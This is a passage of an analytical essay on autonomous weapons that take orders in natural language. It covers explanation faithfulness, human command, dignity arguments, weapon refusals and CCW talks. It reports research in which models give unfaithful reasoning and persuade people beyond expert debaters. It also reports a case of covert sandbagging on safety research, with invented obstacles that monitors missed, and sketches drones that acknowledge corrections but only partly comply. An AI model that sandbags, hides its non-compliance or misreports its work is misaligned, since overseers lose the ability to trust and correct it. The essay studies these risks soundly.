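A Harpy could report at most that a signal matched its list. A munition with a language model might report that it had found a vehicle with a rotating antenna 900 metres from the hospital, and that it was holding fire because a lorry beside the vehicle could be an ambulance. Such a report is much closer to the information Article 36 wanted operators to have. It might also help with tracing, which requires someone who understands the system well enough to answer for it.

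The US Department of Defense directive calls for technology that is "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Under this wording, people must be able to explain the technology, so a weapon that described its choices eloquently would not meet the requirement if nobody could tell whether the descriptions were true. Language could help with the directive's rule that a weapon must stop or request more input when it can't keep to its operators' intentions. The weapon could make the request with a warning light and a button, but one that uses language could also describe the problem.

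### Stated reasons and actual causes

A language model produces an explanation of its choice in the same way as any other text, and the explanation is not guaranteed to describe the calculation behind that choice. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it does describe that calculation.

It matters whether the explanation comes before or after the choice. Suppose a munition outputs only the word "attack", because a one-word answer is the quickest on a small computer, and the operator then asks why. The model takes the order, the image and its own answer as input and writes a plausible continuation. The explanation may be correct, but it played no part in the choice. If the model instead writes out its reasoning before it answers (a "chain of thought"), the reasoning can at least affect the answer.

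*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out what a faithful chain of thought requires. Information should pass from the prompt to the reasoning and from the reasoning to the answer, without a shortcut from prompt to answer. This gives three conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning determines the answer.
- **Completeness:** the reasoning includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer.
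- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Suppose the munition correctly reports that a vehicle has a rotating antenna and is well away from the hospital, and then attacks it. If the model would have attacked any large green vehicle, the antenna did not affect the choice. The model would also attack a large green civilian lorry, and no operator could learn that from the explanation.

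*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) accepts that a model's account of its reasoning can be faithful without putting every internal computation into words, as long as the stated steps are causally relevant and the conclusion depends on them. It warns of misplaced trust, because reasoning can be persuasive without being faithful.

### How faithful stated reasoning is

In the most common test, researchers plant a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that the answer to a multiple-choice question is C. If the hint changes the model's answer but doesn't appear in the reasoning, the reasoning is incomplete. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20 percent of the time. Models without training in reasoning did even worse.

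In a weapon, the hint might be an unverified tip that a lorry belongs to the enemy. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that the tip drove the model's choice. Suppose also that the model mentions a tip in 20 percent of the cases where it mattered and never mentions one that didn't. If the explanation leaves the tip out, the chance that it drove the choice is still

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%

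so reading the explanation has told the analyst almost nothing about the tip.

Other tests alter the reasoning itself. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut it short or removed steps to see whether the model needed them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors and checks whether they affect what the model writes next. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer, but also evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task well. Operators would therefore have more reason to trust written reasoning about how close a blast would come to a hospital, which takes several steps, than about whether an object is a tank, which a model can often recognise without writing anything.

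*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that when a model gave opposite answers to the same question, the two pieces of reasoning were still 96 percent as similar as those behind two matching answers. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed significantly when its answer did. Similarity is a rough measure, since a single word such as "unarmed" can justify a different answer. But if a munition wrote nearly the same paragraph before "attack" as before "hold", an operator would learn little from it about what led to the decision.

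Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used experiments to find what causes odd behaviour in language models. Their software collected 30 answers to each of tens of thousands of prompts. An investigating model picked out odd behaviour, then edited the prompt to see what made the behaviour stop. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was explaining a short program that takes two inputs, called "max" and "min". The program picks a random whole number from zero up to one less than the first input, then adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the inputs were called "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused most of the errors.

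Engineers could investigate a weapon in the same way. If a munition attacked a bus, they could rerun the recorded images with the roof rack painted out, then with the bus in a different colour, and see which change made the model hold fire. The researchers' investigations cost only a dollar or two each. Personnel would then be able to explain the technology, as the directive calls for, without the weapon having to generate an explanation. But the method can't help an operator who has ten seconds to stop a dive.

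Karvonen and colleagues gave one model three tools for reading another model's internal activity and asked it to predict whether a given edit would change the other's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. The smaller of the two models studied had 8 billion parameters, close to the size of the model that Scout AI ran on its vehicles. Frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

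Armies question pilots after a raid even though people also misreport their own reasons. But an investigator can compare a pilot's account with those of others who were there, and the pilot can go to prison for lying. A pilot's hidden bias also affects only that pilot's attacks, while a bias in a model affects every munition that runs it.

### The bomb in *Dark Star*

Even if every explanation were faithful, the hopeful argument would have a gap. Its premise is that control requires understanding, but its conclusion follows only if understanding is enough for control. DiNapoli's test is whether people can both understand outcomes and shape them.

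*Dark Star*, a science-fiction comedy that John Carpenter directed in 1974, separates the two. The crew of a decaying starship destroy unstable planets with bombs that can talk. Malfunctions twice send Bomb 20 out of its bay by mistake, and both times the ship's computer talks it back in. Then an accident damages the computer and the release mechanism, which leaves the bomb stuck to the ship and counting down. In the *darkstar screenplay*, the crew's attempts to stop it go like this:

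1. Lieutenant Doolittle orders the bomb to disarm. It confirms that it has heard him, but says it is programmed to explode in 14 minutes and will do so.
2. Sergeant Pinback tells it that the explosion would kill them all for no reason. He asks whether it would consider waiting, and it says no.
3. Doolittle goes outside in a spacesuit and asks how it knows that anything else exists. It knows the world only through its sensors, he argues, so it has no proof that the order to explode was real. Meanwhile the others search for the key to the fail-safe lock, which would stop the bomb, and can't find it.
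4. With seconds left, the bomb says "I must think on this further" and returns to its bay.
5. Pinback tells it to prepare for new orders. It replies, "You are false data." It decides that nothing exists except itself, and explodes.

The bomb's first answer faithfully explained to the crew what it would do, when and why, but knowing this gave them no control over it.

Control here would mean that the crew could bring about the result they chose, whatever the bomb believed. The key would have let them do that, but they had lost it. Doolittle's argument did influence what the bomb did. But he couldn't have known what the bomb would conclude once it began to doubt its senses, so it was partly luck that the argument delayed the explosion. The delay was still valuable because the crew could have used it to keep looking for the key, but Pinback used it to give the bomb another order.

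The order to disarm failed because the argument that had saved the crew also gave the bomb a reason to ignore them. Doolittle had persuaded it to distrust the order to explode by giving it a reason to distrust everything it heard, including any later order to disarm. When the bomb pointed out that it had no proof Doolittle was real, he answered that the concepts were valid "wherever they originate". That principle is reasonable in a philosophy seminar, but it is a security flaw in a weapon because it lets anyone with a good argument redirect it. An enemy who can communicate with such a weapon has as much influence over it as its commander.

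Bomb 20 can converse, reason and answer honestly, yet the crew has no control over it. That makes the film useful here, even though the bomb is a joke about a machine with a single purpose and engineers could easily build a weapon that disarms on command.

### Questions and corrections

Conversation could help most when an order is unclear. If ordered to attack "nothing near the hospital", a model could request a minimum distance before launch, and the answer would apply to the whole mission. In flight, it could request guidance on something nobody had foreseen, such as a radar vehicle parked beside a school.

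Questions in flight take time. If an operator needs 30 seconds to look at an image and reply, a munition that is circling loses almost nothing, but a missile launcher that has just fired may drive away. The operator's time is limited too. The number of operators a force needs just to answer questions is

operators = D × q × s / 3,600

where D is the number of drones, q the questions each one asks per hour and s the seconds each answer takes. Fifty drones that each ask six questions an hour, at 30 seconds an answer, would keep two and a half people busy without a break. That undermines the promise that one person could command a swarm. If the drones ask fewer questions, the model has to settle more of the doubtful cases itself.

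Language also allows corrections that a stop button can't express, such as "not that lorry, the one behind it". However, the weapon may acknowledge a correction without following it. In an invented scenario by Sahoo, eight surveillance drones are watching a river crossing when the enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target. Three of them accept it. The commander tells the drones to disregard the target, and two of those three comply. The third confirms the instruction but shifts only 40 percent of its sensor time elsewhere. Sahoo proposes to measure this as

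correction impact = actual change in behaviour / intended change

which gives 0.4 here, below the 0.6 that he would require for a moderate correction. An operator who read only the drones' replies would think that all three had obeyed. Sahoo therefore wants operators to send small, harmless corrections from time to time, which the software can't distinguish from ordinary commands, and to measure what changes. The scenario illustrates a proposal and is not evidence of how often real systems behave this way.

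A complete stop need not involve the language model. A coded signal could go straight to ordinary software that cuts power to the fuse or turns the munition away, regardless of the model's output. The Pentagon's principle that AI must be "governable" already calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Such a signal would serve the same purpose as the crew's missing key, and both work only if people can use them in time.

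Both conversation and the stop signal need a radio link, and many weapons can keep operating without one. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing their connection, according to Just Security. The Ukrainian drones that struck airfields deep inside Russia during Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 could also adjust their flight after losing the signal. In both cases an operator selected the target or group of targets. A munition on a wide search might lose its link before anyone had chosen a target. If it then needed an operator's answer and couldn't get one, the directive's wording implies that it should end the engagement. An enemy could then protect its radars by jamming the link, and commanders would be tempted to let the weapon resolve such questions without an operator.

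### Surrender and false messages

The law protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as they stop fighting and don't try to escape. The Harpy has no way to detect such an offer. A weapon doesn't need language to detect one if a person is watching. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island surrendered to an unarmed American reconnaissance drone, whose operators saw them on camera.

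A language model might recognise an offer to surrender when nobody was watching. It could process speech in dozens of languages and, if the munition had a loudspeaker, tell soldiers to leave their rifles and walk to the road. But a microphone on a noisy aircraft may pick up nothing from the ground, so the weapon would often have to rely on gestures. One soldier may raise his hands while the man next to him keeps shooting. A munition also can't guard prisoners. It could hold fire and call for troops, but it might run out of fuel before they arrived.

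Arkin's point that a machine can risk waiting also applies to a doubtful surrender, unless the enemy uses the pause to attack troops nearby. Soldiers would soon learn that shouting "we surrender" made the weapon hold fire, and some would shout it only to escape.

An enemy could also imitate the weapon's commander. Armies can largely prevent this by signing their orders cryptographically, so that the weapon rejects any order without a valid signature. Signatures don't protect against false information that reaches the weapon through its sensors. A vision-language model processes writing in an image as well as objects, so a painted sign could affect how it interprets a genuine order. Sahoo lists this among his control failures, as a case where the command is authentic but an adversary has manipulated its interpretation.

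The rule that a model may cancel an attack in flight but never add a target could also apply to messages the weapon receives. Only signed orders could change what the weapon may attack. Any other message, including an offer of surrender, could only make it hold fire or ask a person. Bomb 20 had no such rule and treated Doolittle's argument the same way as an order.

### Operators and fluent explanations

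A weapon that converses can also influence its operator. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses for success. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

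The AI's advantage appeared to come from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. People also couldn't tell when they were being misled, which is more worrying for weapons. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

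The experiments covered policy and charitable giving, not weapons, and the AI had instructions to persuade. A trained officer with intelligence from other sources might be harder to sway, though one with 20 seconds to decide might be easier. A weapon's software might also become persuasive without anyone intending it. If developers trained it on which explanations operators accepted, it could learn to write explanations that win approval, which would add to automation bias.

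The results suggest keeping a weapon's messages short. An interface could limit each message to 50 words, show the image beside it and always include the best evidence against attacking. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, because even when held to human limits, the AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters.

### Asking what the weapon would do

Operators can avoid some of these problems by asking the weapon for predictions instead of reasons. Engineers can test its answer to "Would you still attack this vehicle without the antenna?" by altering the image, whereas nobody can immediately check its explanation for choosing the vehicle. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The models' predictions improved substantially, even on kinds of prompts they had not trained on. Training them to give open-ended explanations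 had weaker, mixed results.

Language could therefore strengthen control most during planning. A commander could give the model an order and a map with 20 vehicles, have it mark those it would attack, and correct the order until the marks were right. This would work only if the munition carried the same model and testers had checked that the model's marks match what it does in realistic simulations. During the flight, questions and partial corrections could add to an operator's control if the link is secure, the operator has time to answer, and a separate stop signal bypasses the model. After an attack, investigators could use the model's stated reasons as leads, but would have to test them by experiment. If jamming cuts the link, people control the weapon only through the targets, area and time limit they set before launch.

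## Orders, refusal and the moral weight of a human decision

Armies have always had to send people out of reach of their commanders. A patrol leader who loses radio contact has only the orders already given and, if they stop fitting the situation, must work out what the commander would want. Some researchers think this is a better model for controlling autonomous weapons than an operator with a stop button, especially now that a machine can take orders in ordinary words.

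### Meaningful human command

Many Western armed forces say they practise "mission command", which goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army. A commander states what a unit must achieve and why, sets limits, and leaves the method to the subordinate. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to extend this to machines. They object that meaningful human control requires an operator who can watch and step in, which jamming may prevent. They also object that constant oversight gives up much of the speed that made the machine attractive. Under "meaningful human command", a person would give the machine an aim and limits, and it would act within them.

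Their example is a fictional driverless vehicle that evacuates a wounded soldier:

1. The commander orders it aloud to take the soldier to surgery. The vehicle proposes three routes, and the commander picks one with moderate cover.
2. The commander puts concealment ahead of speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time, the vehicle must report back with a recommendation.
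3. The vehicle raises more dust than expected, so it slows down. This adds 2 to 3 percent, which it is free to decide for itself.
4. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without an answer.
5. The message arrives while the vehicle is on the detour, and the commander approves.

Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as good initiative. In an evacuation it probably is, because waiting could kill the patient and a wrong turn would waste only minutes. But a munition might have orders to destroy radar vehicles and to report back before attacking anything within 500 metres of a hospital. Suppose it finds a radar vehicle 450 metres from a hospital, reports back, gets no reply, and attacks because destroying radars was the purpose of the mission. The same reasoning would excuse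 this attack, although it broke the only limit that protected the patients. Commanders would have to say which limits a machine may exceed when it is out of contact and which it may never exceed.

The case that machines are ready for such orders is also weak. In 2020 the analyst Robert Bunker assessed machines against principles of mission command. He thought they could accept risk but could not take part in mutual trust. He thought they only partly met four other principles: shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four ratings to "yes", with qualifications. They cite recent advances in AI, but their main demonstration is the story, in which they chose to have the vehicle interpret its orders correctly.

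Kate Devitt (2023) had used the phrase earlier, in *Meaningful Human Command*, for a more cautious proposal. She is concerned with weapons that act too fast for anyone to follow, or so slowly that nobody keeps paying attention. She proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide.

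A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would run the system through simulations, slowing fast operations and speeding up slow ones so that people could follow each decision. The directive would then set out what the system can do, the conditions it can handle, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, who is responsible for which functions, and what records the system must keep. To be responsible, the commander must understand the likely consequences, be capable of the reasoning involved and be free to refuse. A commander who signs on partial or misleading information doesn't meet these conditions.

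Devitt admits that medical directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and people can't easily discuss every possibility in advance. War is at least as unpredictable. She replies that designers can limit what a machine does, and that it "will not be capable of changing its mind about the agreement". That is true of a Harpy with a list of radar signals, but less certain of a language model, which may interpret the same directive differently after a small change in wording or in the scene.

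Her comparison has another weakness, which is that a care directive has authority because patients have a right to decide what happens to their own bodies, while a commander signs for what will happen to strangers who have not consented. Devitt points out that commanders still risk moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong, but that risk doesn't give them a patient's authority. The medical model is a good reason to plan carefully and write the plan down, but, as Devitt accepts, the decision to attack needs a separate justification.

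### Tool or subordinate?

A weapon that interprets orders does something a rifle can't, but it still differs from a soldier in at least three morally important ways.

A court can punish a soldier. Retraining or deleting a model may prevent the next mistake, but it is closer to repair than to punishment.

Soldiers have a duty to disobey some orders. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a soldier who carries out a manifestly unlawful order can't use the order as a defence. Engineers can train a model to refuse such an order. But nobody could blame the model for obeying, so it has no duty to refuse, and any duty falls on the people who build and use it.

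Soldiers share a form of life with the people they attack. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) cites an episode from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because of the trousers. He had come to shoot at fascists, but a man holding up his trousers "is visibly a fellow-creature, similar to yourself". A language model has processed many descriptions of fear and embarrassment, and might well write that the man is no threat. But it has never been in a position like his, and it can't recognise him as someone like itself.

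A military dog may be a closer comparison than a soldier. It responds to commands, deals with situations its handler did not foresee and sometimes bites the wrong person, for which the handler, not the dog, has to answer. Hepworth and colleagues warn that soldiers could easily start treating machines as they would a dog. In their example, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its algorithm gives too much weight to familiar data, and the soldiers conclude that it has a favourite. A weapon that also talked would encourage this mistake, and soldiers who thought of it as a comrade might check its work less carefully. Treating the weapon as a subordinate is useful when writing its orders, but not when deciding who is to blame.

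### Dignity

Even if a machine could judge attacks as well as a good officer, many critics would still want a person to decide, often for the sake of human dignity. The human rights lawyer Christof Heyns (2017), who had investigated unlawful killings for the UN, wrote of "death by algorithm". In a passage that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, he argued that the target becomes "an object that has to be destroyed" and can't even hope to appeal to the enemy's humanity. Peter Asaro argues that justice depends on human reason, so people can't delegate it to an automated process. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Robert Sparrow locates the wrong in the relationship between attacker and target. He argues that even in war people must respect their enemies' humanity, and that a machine can't do that for them.

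Campaigners also have a tactical reason to rely on dignity. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, note their frequent objection that machines can't tell soldiers from civilians. That objection would fail if the technology improved, and it suggests that machines may kill soldiers as long as civilians are safe.

People already use weapons that kill without regard for anyone's humanity. A gunner may fire at coordinates 20 kilometres away and never learn who was there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. A soldier under shellfire can't appeal to the gunner, and might have a better chance of surviving against a drone that could detect a white flag.

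Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that an officer chose to shell that place at that time and could have considered the people there. But the argument would then forbid attacks that no person had considered individually, rather than weapons that contain AI. It could allow a Harpy sent after one known radar, but it would rule out both a Harpy on a wide search and an anti-personnel mine. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, although mainly because of what they do to civilians.

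The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) adds that such violations would often be invisible. An observer examining two craters could not tell whether a person or a program had selected the targets. A wrong can be real even if nobody notices it, as when someone secretly reads another person's letters. But inspectors would need access to a force's records to enforce a ban, because they could learn little from the results of an attack. The article also notes that China's submissions to the UN talks included essentially all the objections in a Red Cross report except dignity, so an international agreement based on dignity may be hard to reach.

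*Non-Conscious on Conscious Violence* argues that sending non-conscious agents to attack conscious beings undermines norms that are important to us, but doesn't necessarily violate the victims' dignity. This argument avoids having to explain why killing someone with a shell would be more respectful than killing them with a drone, but it depends partly on evidence that the norms weaken.

### Acting for the right reasons

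Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who argued that nobody can codify moral judgement, have a second argument that would apply even to a machine with perfect judgement. They ask us to imagine a sociopath who joins an army in a just war. He doesn't enjoy killing, but he doesn't see harm to others as a reason to avoid an act. He likes guns and travel, and he follows every rule. Something seems wrong with sending him to kill people when a soldier who takes their deaths seriously could go instead. On their view, an autonomous weapon would resemble him because it can't act for moral reasons.

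A rifle can't act for moral reasons either, and nobody thinks it should. The person who fires it supplies the reasons. If an autonomous weapon is a tool, its commander's reasons should be enough, and the comparison with the sociopath fails. The argument applies only to the extent that the machine makes a choice of its own. On a wide search, a commander has a reason to destroy enemy radars in general, but no reason to attack this radar rather than another, because the commander doesn't know it exists.

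Armies also don't select soldiers for their motives. People fight for pay, out of loyalty to their friends, or because the state conscripted them, and the law mostly judges what they do. If the sociopath made far fewer mistakes than the conscientious soldier, many civilians would presumably prefer to meet the sociopath. Purves and his colleagues can accept this, since they claim only that the machine is worse when other things are equal. Their argument would therefore justify choosing a person over a machine when the two perform about equally well, but not when the person would kill many more civilians.

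A language model can generate a statement of a good reason for an attack, such as protecting a town from shelling. This doesn't answer the argument, even if the statement accurately describes the model's calculation, because the sociopath could recite the same sentence. He could also apply the rule about civilian harm correctly without caring whether anyone died.

### Mercy beyond the law

The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. Orwell would have broken no rule by shooting. In an interview with Software Engineering Daily, Shany calls the law "a floor and not a ceiling". Soldiers sometimes spare lawful targets out of pity, doubt that the attack is right, or fear of escalation or retaliation in kind. A weapon that attacked every lawful target could follow the law and still kill more people than soldiers would.

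Suppose, with invented numbers, that human soldiers have 1,000 lawful opportunities to kill an enemy. They hold back 50 times and unlawfully kill 30 civilians. Machines given the same opportunities take all of them and kill ten civilians. The machines have the better legal record, but they kill 1,010 people and the soldiers kill 980. Different numbers could reverse the result, and many people would give more weight to the 20 additional civilians the soldiers killed than to the 50 enemies they spared.

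Shany and Shereshevsky value the choice itself, even when a soldier makes it on a whim, so their case doesn't rest on such totals. They argue that as long as a person can decline to shoot, the target can hope to survive and the soldier is not just part of a mechanism. A machine that will attack whenever its conditions are met removes that possibility for both.

But if all that matters is that the outcome stays open, an engineer could easily arrange that by having the weapon draw a random number and spare one lawful target in 20. The target could then hope to survive, yet it seems odd to say that a lottery respects human dignity. Shany and Shereshevsky suggest a reply when they note that any mercy from a machine would be pre-scripted. That implies that it also matters who makes the choice, and perhaps why. Their argument then depends more on compassion and human relationships than they intend.

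They also accept that other considerations could outweigh the argument, especially if machines dramatically outperformed people and greatly reduced suffering. They add that it would lose force if engineers built weapons that held fire in cases where the law allowed an attack. They see few signs that states plan to build such weapons, but language would make them easier to build. A commander could tell a munition not to attack soldiers who are bathing, eating or carrying wounded friends, which would be hard to express as a list of radar signals. Such an order would be a real gain for the people it spared, but it would not reproduce Orwell's decision, because he responded to something that no order had mentioned.

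Their argument also underestimates the problem with software that only recommends targets. It treats such software as much less troubling because the officer can still formally refuse. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, cite a report of people approving as many as 80 targets an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each. At that pace, the officer's theoretical freedom to show mercy does very little for the people targeted.

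### Heller and the idealised soldier

The arguments so far compare machines with people who could show respect, act for good reasons or take pity. Kevin Jon Heller (2023), a professor of international law, objects that critics imagine an idealised soldier who sees the world accurately, reasons well, is immune to fear and anger, and reliably does what he has decided. Decades of psychological research show that people aren't like this, particularly in danger. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do.

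Schwarz and Renic reply that no criticism they know of depends on soldiers being good. They object that machines have no conception of the value of a life or the horror of a violent death, while the law assumes people who do, however flawed. They also accuse Heller of comparing real soldiers with imaginary machines. He had cited a company's claim of 94.78 percent accuracy to show how well software recognises objects. His figure for weapon detection, nearly 95 percent, came from a promotional video for a product that finds concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls.

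Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, accepts that such claims deserve scepticism. He would compare machines with soldiers separately for each kind of combat, and a state that wants to use a weapon must show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would. He thinks weapons could meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but that in dense cities it might take decades or never happen. He also argues that machines are easier to train than soldiers, because machines don't need sleep and no exercise can give soldiers a realistic fear of death.

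Heller is less sympathetic to appeals to mercy. The emotions that make soldiers spare an enemy come with others that make them kill prisoners, and he thinks sparing lawful targets probably makes war less humane, because the spared man may kill someone the next day. That may be true of a soldier who will soon be back at his gun, but it is less convincing for one about to desert. Nobody can settle the point without knowing how often soldiers spare people and what those people do afterwards.

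The two sides also disagree about precedents. Heller points to CAPTOR, an American sea mine that waited on the seabed and released a torpedo when it detected a submarine, and to "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at a place without knowing who is in it. Schwarz and Renic fairly answer that AI weapons would identify targets from a much broader set of characteristics than CAPTOR did. Their answer about reconnaissance by fire is weaker. They say that a soldier who shoots into a treeline still understands what it means to kill, but this understanding helps a farmer behind the trees only if it sometimes persuades the soldier not to shoot.

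Heller then offers his critics a choice. If they think machines will never match soldiers, they are making a prediction and should change their minds if it turns out wrong. If they would reject the machines anyway, they must accept that more civilians will die so that people can do the killing. A critic could instead say that a human decision has some value but not unlimited value, which is roughly Shany and Shereshevsky's position. Somebody then has to say how many extra civilian deaths a human decision is worth, and nobody in this debate has given a number. Keeping a person in charge might be worth it if the machine would save one civilian in a long war, but it is very hard to defend if the machine would save thousands.

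### When a machine refuses

The freedom to disobey also protects people from unlawful orders. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers. Some of the soldiers refused to shoot, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of fleeing villagers. He told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked the villagers. An ordinary weapon works for anyone who can operate it. A weapon with a language model could refuse an order to attack a village, as chatbots already refuse some requests, and it would not face a court martial for doing so. Such refusals would matter more as machines replaced soldiers, because governments have so far needed the cooperation of many people to carry out a massacre.

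Human refusals also have the advantage that they come from different people. If each of 30 soldiers has a one in ten chance of refusing an atrocity, independently of the others, the chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

and one refusal can be enough to produce a witness, or someone like Thompson. Thirty munitions that run the same model and receive the same order would probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance of any refusal would be much closer to 10 percent. Training might raise it to 99 percent, in which case the villagers would be much safer with the machines. But someone who could retrain the model might also lower it to zero overnight, for every munition at once. Nobody can do that to an army of people.

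This dependence on training is also the main argument against letting weapons refuse orders. A developer would have influenced which orders a weapon obeys long before any commander gave one. The commander answers to a superior and, in a democracy, ultimately to voters, while the developer may answer only to a company's owners. Lawyers can read the restrictions a supplier places on how customers use a model, but no one can read the model's parameters to find out exactly what it will refuse. An enemy might learn by experiment what triggers some refusals, and then arrange red crosses or crowds so that lawful orders look unlawful.

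Refusals would often be mistaken even if the model were fairly accurate. Suppose that one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and that the model refuses 95 percent of unlawful orders and 2 percent of lawful ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it would refuse about ten that were unlawful and 200 that were lawful, so only about one refusal in 22 would be correct. Commanders would soon expect refusals to be mistakes, and might demand a way to switch off the model's ability to refuse.

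When a soldier refuses an order, the commander can give it to someone else, and a court may later decide who was right. A weapon's refusal could work similarly. The munition would hold fire and report its reason, and a second officer and a lawyer would review the order. If they found it lawful, they could use another weapon. The developer would have delayed the attack by building in the refusal, but people in the chain of command would still make the decision. If the weapon refused one order in 50, the delay might be tolerable for planned strikes. It would be much less acceptable for a ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile, because a mistaken refusal could kill everyone on board. Such a gun fires at objects and has little need to refuse, so designers could reserve refusal for weapons that attack people or places where people may be.

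### Open refusal and hidden non-compliance

That arrangement requires the weapon to refuse openly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some AI safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16 percent of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as research on making models more capable, and about 10 percent when the work was framed as safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

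OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts but didn't find the exact cause. It said an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

The finding shows that a developer's monitors can miss a model that neither follows an instruction properly nor openly refuses it. The tasks had nothing to do with weapons, though, and the finding doesn't show that a model in a weapon would behave the same way. Suppose a munition searching a valley for air-defence radars finds one beside a clinic. If it reports the radar and says it won't attack because of the clinic, the commander can send aircraft another way. If it spares the clinic but reports that it found nothing, the commander may send them over the valley, where the radar could guide a missile that kills their crews.

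People also show mercy without announcing it. Orwell simply didn't shoot, and other soldiers have no doubt missed on purpose without telling their officers. There is reason to admire this in people and still condemn it in machines. Orwell's decision affected one shot, and he didn't falsely report that the trench was empty. A model that hid its non-compliance could affect every weapon that ran it, and its reports might be the only information the commander had.

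An army could test for this behaviour much as OpenAI did, by giving a model pairs of simulated missions that are equally difficult but differ in how morally doubtful they appear. If each mission were scored only as a success or failure, the army would need roughly 500 missions of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap like the one between 16 and 10 percent. Chupilkin's experiment suggests that a model might still behave differently if it recognised the test, so commanders would also need a check that doesn't depend on the model, such as ordinary software that records every radar signal and flags any missing from the weapon's report.

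## What states and AI suppliers have agreed and refused

An army that wants its weapons to take orders in ordinary language must follow its own government's rules and any treaty the government has joined. It usually also needs a private company to supply the language model. In 2026 the rules, the treaty talks and the supply of models were all in dispute.

On Saturday 21 November, a day later than planned, the 128 parties to the CCW ended a review conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist reports that they instead gave their group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. They will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

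### What the experts agreed in September

The experts can build on the report they adopted on the night of 4 September 2026 after three years of work. The group decides by consensus, so any government can block a sentence. On the last evening its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed to "stop the clock" so the session could run past its deadline.

The report sets out "elements" that a future instrument might contain. Most states in the group wanted these to include a requirement for meaningful human control. According to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, by a former member of the American delegation, the United States and others objected that the phrase means different things to different states and so can't serve as a binding rule. The experts' December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead.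 By the end of August 2026 the draft required "human judgment and control" and added that this "does not imply constant direct human control".

The order of the words then changed from "human judgement and control". When In den Bosch presented the adopted report a week later, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said that "control and human judgment" must ensure that attacks comply with the law of armed conflict. Most readers would take the earlier wording to include human control, but the new order leaves open whether a person has to do the controlling.

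The December draft also lists what states should do to keep control. They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should be able to deactivate it in time, or have it deactivate or destroy itself. A person should assess the legal obligations, and the weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention.

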